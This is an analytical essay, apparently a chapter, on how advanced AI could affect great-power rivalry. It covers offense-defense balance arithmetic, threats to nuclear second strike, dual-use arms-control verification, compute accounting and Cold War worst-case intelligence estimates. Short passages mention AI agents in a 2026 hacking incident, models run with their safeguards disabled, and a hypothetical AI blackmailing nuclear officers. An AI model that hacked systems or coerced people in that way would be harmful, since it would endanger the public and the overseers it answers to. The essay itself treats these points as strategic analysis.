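Even if abundance satisfies every greedy state, as optimists expect, rival governments cannot observe the change in motives, so they will keep their old beliefs about those states.

In Drexler's scores for two great powers, when racing cut the value of victory to 60, a state without greed did better to cooperate only if it put the chance of its rival seeking domination below about 26 per cent. If both states put that chance at 40 per cent before abundance arrived, and neither has seen any reason to revise it, both still arm, and each scores zero when both could have scored 95.

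Leaders might instead accept Drexler's argument in general, without waiting for proof about a particular rival, and cut their estimate of the chance that a rival is greedy to 20 per cent. That would be low enough for cooperation if only greedy states armed, but a satisfied rival may also arm out of fear. If a greedy rival is certain to arm, a state should cooperate only if it thinks a satisfied rival is less than about 7 per cent likely to arm. Even if no state were greedy and every state knew it, each would still do better to arm if it thought its rival more than 26 per cent likely to arm out of fear. This is a problem for Schweller, because states that know one another to be harmless can still end up in an arms race.

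Arming would also hide the change in motives. A satisfied state that builds weapons out of fear looks much the same from outside as it did when it was greedy, and defence planners, who tend to assume the worst, would have little reason to look again. Its rivals would keep the stronger forces and firmer threats they had adopted to deter it. Those may have been sensible when the state was greedy, but now they would frighten a satisfied one. In time, the conduct Kydd describes might reveal the change, since a satisfied state has less reason to bully weaker neighbours. But convincing a rival could take years, and rapid AI-driven growth could shift the military balance before then.

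## Whether advanced AI favours attack over defence

A state that cannot tell what its rival's motives are can still feel safe if an attack on it would almost certainly fail. So it matters a great deal whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

### Measuring the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes $3 billion of forces to break through $1 billion of defences, the balance is three to one. A higher ratio means a safer defender. They thought critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure, but Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists.

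No single ratio of attack to defence spending covers every kind of fighting. Two countries may be quite safe from each other's tanks but vulnerable to each other's hackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio may also change as both sides spend more, though people often treat it as fixed. If $3 billion of attack just overcomes $1 billion of defence, there is no particular reason to expect $30 billion to just overcome $10 billion. This matters in a world made rich by AI, where both sides could spend ten times as much.

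### What happens when both sides spend more

In the simplest contest function, only the ratio of arms matters, so equal growth leaves both states as safe as they were. Garfinkel and Dafoe think many real conflicts work differently. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half its border. An invader can go through the other half. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the invader's larger army can no longer go around it. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have done much better.

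Their model of an invasion has ten points along a front. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the defender must spread its unit across all ten points while the attacker concentrates on one, so 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. As both forces grow, the attacker at first benefits from gaps in the defence, but loses that advantage as the defender fills them.

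They find the same pattern in the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that attackers can exploit because the software's makers and users don't know about them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the number that the attacker can expect to use is

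*A* × (100 − *D*) / 100

| Flaws each side finds | Share of all flaws the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | about 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

If AI makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws, the effect depends on where they started. If each side goes from finding 5 flaws to finding 50, the attacker has five times as many to use, but if each goes from 10 to 100, the attacker has none. Abundance moves both sides down this table because richer states can spend more on the search and better AI finds more flaws per dollar. But it is very hard to say how far down the table they are now.

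Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if the enemy fires 10, and 200 get through if it fires 1,000. The ship could keep that number from rising only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Drones, however, can hover and coordinate, so a large enough defensive swarm might seal off the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

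Even a shift towards defence may not help at first. In Trager's model, states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a very strong advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive.

### Hackers and defenders

The table assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this for power grids and water systems. Operators often cannot shut these systems down to update them, and some of the companies that wrote the software no longer exist, so flaws can stay open for years after someone has found them. If the defender fixed only 60 per cent of the flaws it found, an attacker could still use 40 after both sides had found all 100. The paper concludes that AI often favours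 attack, both against such infrastructure and in biology, where it takes longer to develop a cure than to release a new pathogen.

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. Their RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they think AI could begin to reverse the attacker's present advantage in cyberspace by writing code with fewer flaws. In the table's terms, a program might have 20 flaws instead of 100. Once each side had found 20, the attacker would have none left to use, compared with 16 in the original program.

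The RAND researchers also see two problems with using AI for defence. Anyone who takes over the AI that guards a network controls the network. Better code also helps new software first, while many of the targets where an attack would do the most harm run on old software.

Evidence from 2026 so far shows more clearly what AI can do in an attack than which side it helps more. Rendall and colleagues cite two August 2026 reports, one from OpenAI and one from the research group METR, on a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Such incidents show that the danger is real, but defenders can use the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If both find exactly the same flaws and the defender fixes them in time, the attacker has none left to exploit, however hard it searches.

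### The threat to nuclear retaliation

The great powers' safety from one another rests largely on a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. If AI let one state take this ability from its rivals, that state could threaten them with destruction at little risk to itself, and would be close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might let a state attack without suffering retaliation. It might find hidden submarines, pinpoint mobile missile launchers on land, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. They also think superintelligence could speed up all military research and so produce weapons that nobody has thought of yet. In their view, a state that had superintelligence alone might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

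The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI, even if superintelligent, is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that a state can use these weapons to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This makes the relative size of armies and economies much less important. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

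If Fearon is right, the contest function is a poor guide to relations between nuclear powers. Under that formula, a state with a hundredth of its rival's arms would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning, but a few dozen well-hidden warheads might be enough to stop even a country that AI had made enormously rich from conquering it. This is probably the best reason to think that uneven growth need not terrify the slower-growing state.

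### Why a disarming strike is so difficult

Fearon considers the danger that an AI could break into a rival's nuclear command system and disable or take over the weapons. He proposes disconnecting the system from outside networks much more thoroughly than states do now ("air-gapping"), and protecting any necessary radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Disabling the command system would also give the attacker only a limited time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, though he thinks the world would then probably have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

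To destroy the weapons, an attacker must find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hit them all at nearly the same time. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.995 per cent chance against each.

The defender can make the search harder by using decoys and by making choices at random. If a commander picks a submarine's route by tossing a coin in a closed room, even a superintelligence cannot predict the route, because it has no information about how the coin landed.

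Fearon draws here on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that a disarming strike would require combining data from a great many sensors into one accurate picture, and that this problem is too complex for any computer to solve reliably. He and Alvin Moon also wrote a 2025 paper on the limits that physics and computational complexity place on superintelligent machines. Geist co-wrote the RAND study too, and ScienceBlog reports that it describes combining sensor data as "NP-hard". No known method is guaranteed to solve large problems of this kind exactly in a reasonable time.

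Good approximations can be enough for an NP-hard problem, as they are when airlines schedule their crews, but they are not much use for a disarming strike. An AI that found 95 per cent of 200 launchers would miss ten, and ten nuclear missiles could destroy ten cities.

The RAND researchers also expect AI to help the side that is hiding. They imagine "fog of war machines" that would run large numbers of decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Hendrycks and his co-authors list such machines among possible superweapons. They could help conceal an attack, but they would strengthen deterrence if a state used them only to keep its missiles hidden.

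One weakness of the 13 per cent figure is that it treats the chance of success against each target as independent. If AI discovered one method that revealed every submarine at once, the whole strike might depend on whether that method worked. The attacker would then face the problem that Fearon emphasises most, which is that it could not test the strike. It could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about things it had never observed, and it would have no good way to check the AI's estimate of success before putting its own cities at risk.

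### Getting past a perfect shield

Missile defence faces a similar problem, because the other side can build more missiles, add decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. The arithmetic of the ship's interceptors suggests that more missiles on both sides would mean more warheads getting through. In this case, an advantage for attack can keep the peace, because neither side can protect its cities from retaliation.

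Even a perfect missile shield would not stop attacks by other routes. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices the same way. Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them to attack airfields. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences.

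Fearon's only reply to the suggestion that AI might detect every smuggled bomb is "That would really be something." His argument is weakest here, because he expresses disbelief without identifying anything that would prevent AI from doing this.

His countermeasures are also rather frightening. They include missiles that nobody can contact after launch and nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities. He acknowledges that restoring deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. Two rich countries might each keep the ability to retaliate and still be more afraid of each other than they are today.

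Rendall and colleagues raise a different objection to Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They are writing about the danger of losing control of AI, but the point also applies to disarming strikes. They suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

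The objection is a good one, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely the threat is. Fearon points out that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Some of the obstacles he describes would also remain however clever the AI was. It would still lack information the defender had kept from it and be unable to rehearse the attack.

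Fearon and his critics disagree less about what could happen in a crisis. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in cold blood, and worries more about a confrontation in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons, even if the fear were unjustified.

### Armies, drones and countries without nuclear weapons

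Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in ordinary warfare once more than one state has it. An army that wants to take territory has to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons make it easier to hit. AI could also make leaders less confident about starting complicated operations, since they could never be sure an enemy had not already hacked their systems. But if only one side could shut down its enemy's communications and protect its own, it might have a large advantage for a while. Drones have aided both attack and defence, helping Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold off Russian advances.

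The RAND researchers expect numbers to matter more. They use Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 300 fighter jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy drone, met 950 of the drones, the jets' strength would be 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' would be 950², or 902,500, so the drones would win. ScienceBlog reports that a Chinese J-20 fighter might cost 4.7 times as much as one such robotic aircraft, in which case all 950 would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

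Large numbers of drones can serve an attacker or a defender. Countries without nuclear weapons have the most reason to worry about a rich neighbour's drones, because Fearon's main argument does not apply to them. He accepts that the first states to use AI well on the battlefield might seize limited territory even from a nuclear power. He also mentions that China could use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

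### Drexler's defensive stability

Drexler hopes that all sides could be safe together if AI built defences on a vast scale and rivals inspected them. If he is right, a state would have little to fear even from a much richer neighbour.

Some evidence suggests that advanced AI would favour defence. Better code would make networks safer without threatening anyone, and Fearon expects defence to gain on the battlefield. But a much poorer state would need defence to have a large advantage. If its rival is ten times richer and both spend the same share of their income, each dollar it spends on defence has to offset ten dollars of attack. Nuclear retaliation can probably do this, as North Korea shows. It is far less clear that tanks, drones or interceptors could.

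Who builds defences first also matters. Suppose two states have 200 nuclear missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80 per cent of the other's, leaving the victim 40 to fire back. Now suppose that one state builds a shield that stops 95 per cent of incoming missiles. If it attacks, only two of the 40 get through. Once the other state has the same shield, a surprise attack destroys only about eight of its missiles, and about ten of the remaining 192 get through in reply. So the most dangerous time is after one side has its shield and before the other does. During that time a purely defensive system makes it safer for its owner to attack, and a state that expects to finish second has a reason to attack before the first shield is ready.

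States could reduce this danger by first building defences that protect their weapons and networks, and building shields for their cities last or not at all. A better-hidden submarine makes its owner safer but doesn't weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. If the two sides did build shields, they would have to build them at the same pace, and each would need to be able to check the other's progress. An inspector could count interceptors but could not tell from the count how good their software was, and a software update might improve every interceptor overnight.

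Faster technological progress makes inspection even harder. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research. If AI sped up military technology tenfold, a treaty that took five years to agree would arrive after the equivalent of 50 years of progress at the earlier pace. Brundage proposes starting now and using AI to help check compliance, so that verification speeds up along with weapons development.

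## Why AI for wealth is hard to tell from AI for war

Counting interceptors is at least possible, because little else looks like them. But a data centre that designs vaccines looks just like one that designs warheads, and a country that hopes to grow rich from AI will build many data centres. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain when this kind of resemblance defeats arms control, and they apply their theory to AI in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues.

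### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, including several that states have managed to limit, so dual use can't be the only obstacle to arms control. Vaynman and Volpe think the prospects for an agreement depend on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability, which Jervis applied to offensive and defensive forces, here means how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian. Vaynman and Volpe look at whether military and civilian versions of a technology differ physically, come out of different development programmes and are deployed differently, and at how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has big guns and heavy armour, and shipyards build it by different methods from a freighter, but a small military drone may be identical to one used for wedding photography.

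*Integration* is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to check. Someone who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones will also see how it builds its motors and how many aircraft it could produce in a war. This information is useful to competitors and to anyone choosing targets.

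| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range missiles after 1970. | Inspections would expose secrets, but states can often check from outside. Warships, aircraft. |
| **Hard to tell** | States need intrusive inspections and can afford them. Nuclear technology. | The "dead zone". States need intrusive inspections and can't afford them. Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970. |

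Suppose a treaty is worth 20 to each side, and neither will sign unless it has a 70 per cent chance of catching a cheat. For warships, satellites might be enough. For reactors, inspectors have to go inside, and what they see lowers the treaty's value to the host by 5, to 15. For a technology used throughout the army and economy, the same access might lower it by 50, so both sides would reject a treaty they otherwise wanted.

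Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Outside the dead zone, states reached agreements in 21 of 24 cases, although victors imposed three of these on defeated powers. Inside it, they reached an agreement in only one of five cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. These counts are only modest evidence, because Vaynman and Volpe judged both the properties and the outcomes themselves, and one of the failures is motor vehicles, which few governments probably ever wanted to ban.

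Technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart offer more persuasive evidence that this affects arms control. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads above ground. American intelligence could now tell them apart, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles.

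Peaceful spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons after the 1960s. In 1967, American officials thought they could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit without inspections, and the Outer Space Treaty included none. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle harmless. Three rounds of talks failed. The end of détente doesn't fully explain the failure, since the same governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress. Both countries' forces had also come to depend on satellites, and the Reagan administration later thought inspections would reveal too much about them.

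### Why states accepted nuclear inspectors

Nuclear technology is also hard to classify. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and in 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be closest to a military one. States still admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept inspections because nuclear plants have very few uses and are separate from other facilities, so an inspector learns very little about the rest of a country's military, such as its tanks.

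In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no fears for the rest of the country's defences. They also thought inspections would give the Soviets less reason to attack, by letting them check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

Military AI is just as hard to tell from civilian AI, but it is not isolated from other uses. To tell them apart, an inspector would probably have to examine a system's code and training data. But if related models plan an army's supplies, guide its drones and run the country's largest companies, an inspector who studies one of them also learns something about the rest. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

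AI could also push other technologies into the dead zone. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors because warships were easy to recognise. The chapter describes a hypothetical self-steering cargo ship that carries missile launchers. Because it has no crew quarters or other telltale features, it looks like any other cargo ship from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe are more confident about AI than their evidence allows. Their survey covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but leaves out technologies that improve these, such as microprocessors and propulsion. They describe AI as mainly a technology of this kind. They explain that states have never agreed to limit the excluded technologies, but may have had little to gain from trying. States might have a great deal to gain from limiting AI, and there is no good historical example of a technology of this kind that states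 had so much reason to limit.

### Why building for abundance alarms a rival

Outsiders mostly see AI's buildings, power lines and deliveries of chips. Suppose a rival thinks there is a one in five chance that a new data centre will do weapons work. If the government would build the same centre whether or not it planned weapons work, the rival learns nothing about the centre's purpose by watching the construction, and the estimate is still one in five when the centre opens.

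As a country acquires more computing power, the weapons programme it could hide also grows. Suppose it could divert 5 per cent of its computing power without outsiders noticing. With a million advanced chips, it could hide a project that uses 50,000. If AI makes it rich and it expands its stock to ten million, it could hide one that uses 500,000. A rival whose own stock has grown as fast is in much the same position as before, but a rival that still has a million chips now faces a possible secret programme with half as many chips as it owns.

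The owner can't remove this fear just by being sincere. The data centre may really exist for medicine and manufacturing, but without any change to the building, a model that helps to discover drugs could also help to design a pathogen, and a factory's planning software could organise an army's supplies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest in their chapter that with AI, armed forces could convert civilian systems in hours instead of months. So even if a rival established that a data centre was doing only civilian work today, it would have little assurance about next week.

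### Two releases from late 2026

In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users, but its strong safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

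Mythos's most valuable skills are also the worrying ones. It scores 89.6 per cent on a test of rediscovering known software flaws and 85.1 per cent on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The first skill helps people repair software and the second helps them develop medicines, but both would also be useful in a weapons programme.

Mythos is not a weapon, and its users are supposed to be defenders and medical researchers. But Mythos and Fable differ in their safeguards and in who may use them, so the company can move from one to the other without training a new model or building anything. Governments already work with models that have their safeguards disabled. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared American models with a Chinese one, it tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have, to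 measure everything they could do. A Chinese analyst with a Fable subscription could therefore learn a lot about what the model does for engineers and accountants, but very little about who is using it without the safeguards.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to change the model itself by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot publishes its models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them afterwards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 per cent, and the released version solved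 81 per cent.

Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The most likely reason is that breaking into software takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of work. A model that gets better at finding bugs in customers' programs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. It may be impossible to remove the military ability without damaging the commercial one.

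Published weights solve part of the inspection problem, since a foreign government can test K3.1 Pro thoroughly without asking permission. But those tests cover only the model that Moonshot chose to publish. Moonshot also tested the stronger version, so it must have trained it. The published weights don't show who has a copy of the stronger version, or whether someone has trained the missing skills back into the public one.

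### Marking military systems

Engineers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and this happened to help arms control by making the missiles easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe propose doing this deliberately for AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel", which would require members to make military systems recognisable but would not limit AI.

Military models might carry a cryptographic mark, run on separate hardware and isolated networks, and reason in ways an auditor could follow. Members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies would probably join for commercial reasons, just as American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

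A mark can show that a system is military, but an unmarked system could be military too, just as someone in ordinary clothes could be a soldier. The scheme would still be useful if armies routinely used separate hardware, because their AI work would then be easier to see and harder to move back into civilian buildings unnoticed. It would help least with a case like Fable and Mythos, where a marked product and an unmarked one could share the same weights. Marked buildings would also be easier to bomb, so a government might be reluctant to mark the ones it most depends on.

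### Accounting for compute

Another approach is to count the machines and pay less attention to the software. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, comes from expensive chips in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity. In this respect it is more like enriched uranium than code. If inspectors could learn enough from the chips alone, they would not need to see the secrets in the models, and part of AI might no longer be in the dead zone.

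*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and others, urged AI laboratories to try measuring precisely how much compute a single project used. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, sketches how a treaty between the United States and China could use such measurements. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask to visit when something didn't match. Later, the chips themselves might use cryptography to attest to how they had been used, without disclosing the details of the training.

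How well this works depends on how much chip time the records leave unexplained. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips, and the treaty covers any training run that would take all of them a month. If the records account for 92 per cent of the chips' time, the country could secretly complete a run of that size in just over a year on the missing 8 per cent. If they account for 99 per cent, it would take more than eight years, and the chips would probably be obsolete first. Good records can therefore make secret training on known chips very slow, but they don't cover data centres that nobody has declared or found.

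Logs of chip use reveal very little about what a model is for. The two versions of K3.1 Pro probably needed about the same amount of compute, so a log would not have shown which one was trained on cyberattacks. Fable and Mythos share a model, so a record of its training could not distinguish them. Kimi's hacking score more than doubled through further training of an existing model, and a threshold set high enough to catch only the creation of large new models might have missed that change. Once training is over, a log may show that the chips are in use, but not whether someone is using them to design a drug or a toxin.

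### Proving a negative

Daley doubts that better monitoring technology would settle the matter, and takes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban as a warning. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking required on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. If one of ten suspicious tremors in a year were a bomb, three inspections chosen at random would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 70 per cent chance. Seismologists could not say which number was enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

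Daley argues that solving one problem of AI verification can make another worse. Records detailed enough to expose a secret training run might also expose how efficiently a laboratory trains its models. If the laboratory blurs the details, doubts remain, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspections. Better AI for analysing the records would not remove the conflict, because it would extract more secrets as well as catch more cheating.

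Daley therefore proposes that both countries keep developing AI but warn each other of their largest runs. Even this bargain would work only if neither side expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a state that thought it was about to win would have no reason to warn its rival. The cartel has the same weakness. Vaynman and Volpe accept in a footnote that it could fail if reaching AGI first allowed one state to eliminate its adversaries. Both schemes are therefore most likely to work between rivals who already doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

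Vaynman and Volpe also suggest that states could make rules about what others do with AI instead of what AI they possess. A rule against attacking power grids, for example, would not require states to inspect each other's code. But they acknowledge that a state would discover a violation only after the damage. A government might accept that risk for a hacked port, but it is unlikely to accept it for an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces.

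## Why defence planners assume the worst

A government that can't inspect a rival's weapons still has to decide how many of its own to build. Most defence ministries rely heavily on *capability-based assessment*, which means judging a rival by what its forces could do and giving little weight to what its leaders seem to want. This makes sense because intentions are hidden in a few people's heads and can change in a week if one of those people dies or loses an election. A fleet takes ten years to build, so a ministry that waits for proof of hostility may get it too late. Planners also know that people will forgive them much more readily for buying too many interceptors than for buying too few.

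### Preparing at long odds

Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance of war with its neighbour in the next decade. War would cost it $1 trillion if it was unprepared and $500 billion if it was prepared, and preparing costs $10 billion. Its expected loss is $50 billion if it does nothing and $35 billion if it prepares, including the cost of preparing. Preparing is therefore worthwhile even though there is a 95 per cent chance that war will not happen, and it would be worthwhile at any chance of war above 2 per cent.

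The threshold above which the government should prepare stays at 2 per cent even if AI makes both countries ten times richer. Each country then has about ten times as much to lose, but keeping up with the other's forces also costs about ten times as much.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the preparations cannot change the 5 per cent chance of war. If arming frightens the neighbour and raises that chance to 9 per cent, the expected loss is $45 billion plus the $10 billion spent on preparations, which is worse than doing nothing. The common comparison of weapons to insurance leaves out this risk, since buying fire insurance doesn't normally make a fire more likely.

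The neighbour's planners make the same calculation, and each side sees the other building weapons. If both understood that even a peaceful state would build in this situation, neither would learn anything from the building, and each would still put the chance that the other is hostile at 5 per cent. But suppose both think that in each round a hostile state is certain to build and a peaceful one has only a one-in-four chance of doing so. Their estimates then rise to 17 per cent after one round of building, 46 per cent after a second and 77 per cent after a third. Both sets of planners could say they had followed the evidence, though neither government ever wanted a war.

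In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff writes that American intelligence estimators erred towards the worst plausible case during the Cold War. They thought that overstating the Soviet threat would bring only "over insurance", and they hardly ever considered that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones. The evidence from the Soviet side is thinner, but Garthoff thinks it points to similar exaggeration there. Both sides' agencies always assumed that the other would start any war.

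### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At an air display in 1955, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since part of any fleet is always under repair, they inferred that there could be 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The American agencies had few other sources, and soon forecast a huge bomber force and warned of a "bomber gap". Photographs from U-2 spy planes and closer study of Soviet aircraft factories corrected the forecasts fairly quickly. According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the forecast of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959 fell from 250–450 in the 1957 estimate to 100–150 in the 1958 estimate.

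By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Americans had begun to worry about a "missile gap" in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The table compares some of the forecasts Garthoff collected with what the Soviets actually had.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Actual Soviet forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers |
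| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | About 70 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,150 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, and then no more | 709 by 1964 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

Part of the error in the missile forecasts came from confusing what the Soviets could do with what they would do. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that the agencies forecast how many missiles the Soviets would be able to deploy, and that people then compared this with the number the United States planned to deploy. The defence secretary did not start giving Congress a figure for what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960.

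The last two rows of the table are harder to explain, because in those cases the estimators were not pessimistic enough. Garthoff blames *mirror-imaging*, the habit of assuming that a rival sees the world as you do. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach America, so they were puzzled that the Soviets spent so much on weapons for Europe and Asia. Those weapons were an obvious priority for Soviet leaders, because American nuclear forces were based close to their borders. In the mid-1960s, the estimators also assumed that the Soviets would be content with a modest deterrent.

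Planners who forecast a rival's weapons have to guess at its intentions, even when they use capability-based assessment, which is meant to avoid such guesses. They can't count weapons that don't exist yet, so any forecast depends on what the rival will want to build. American estimators acknowledged this in 1956, when they wrote that they had to judge how Soviet leaders might see their own future needs.

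Air Force intelligence treated Soviet hostility as evidence of Soviet weapons. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958–59, the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems. The Air Force thought the Soviets had finished the missile and were already deploying it. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the Air Force still estimated about 50. Its dissent, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), lists the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one of four main reasons.

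According to the Arms Control Association, high estimates of Soviet missile numbers also benefited the Air Force as an institution, and John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, stood to gain from them too. Khrushchev helped them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

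American planners really did believe in the missile gap. In December 1960 the Air Force warned that the Soviets might use their advantage to force a showdown within 24 months, and Kennedy sped up the American missile programme soon after taking office. The Cuban missile crisis fell within those 24 months, but Garthoff traces it to Soviet weakness.

### Team B

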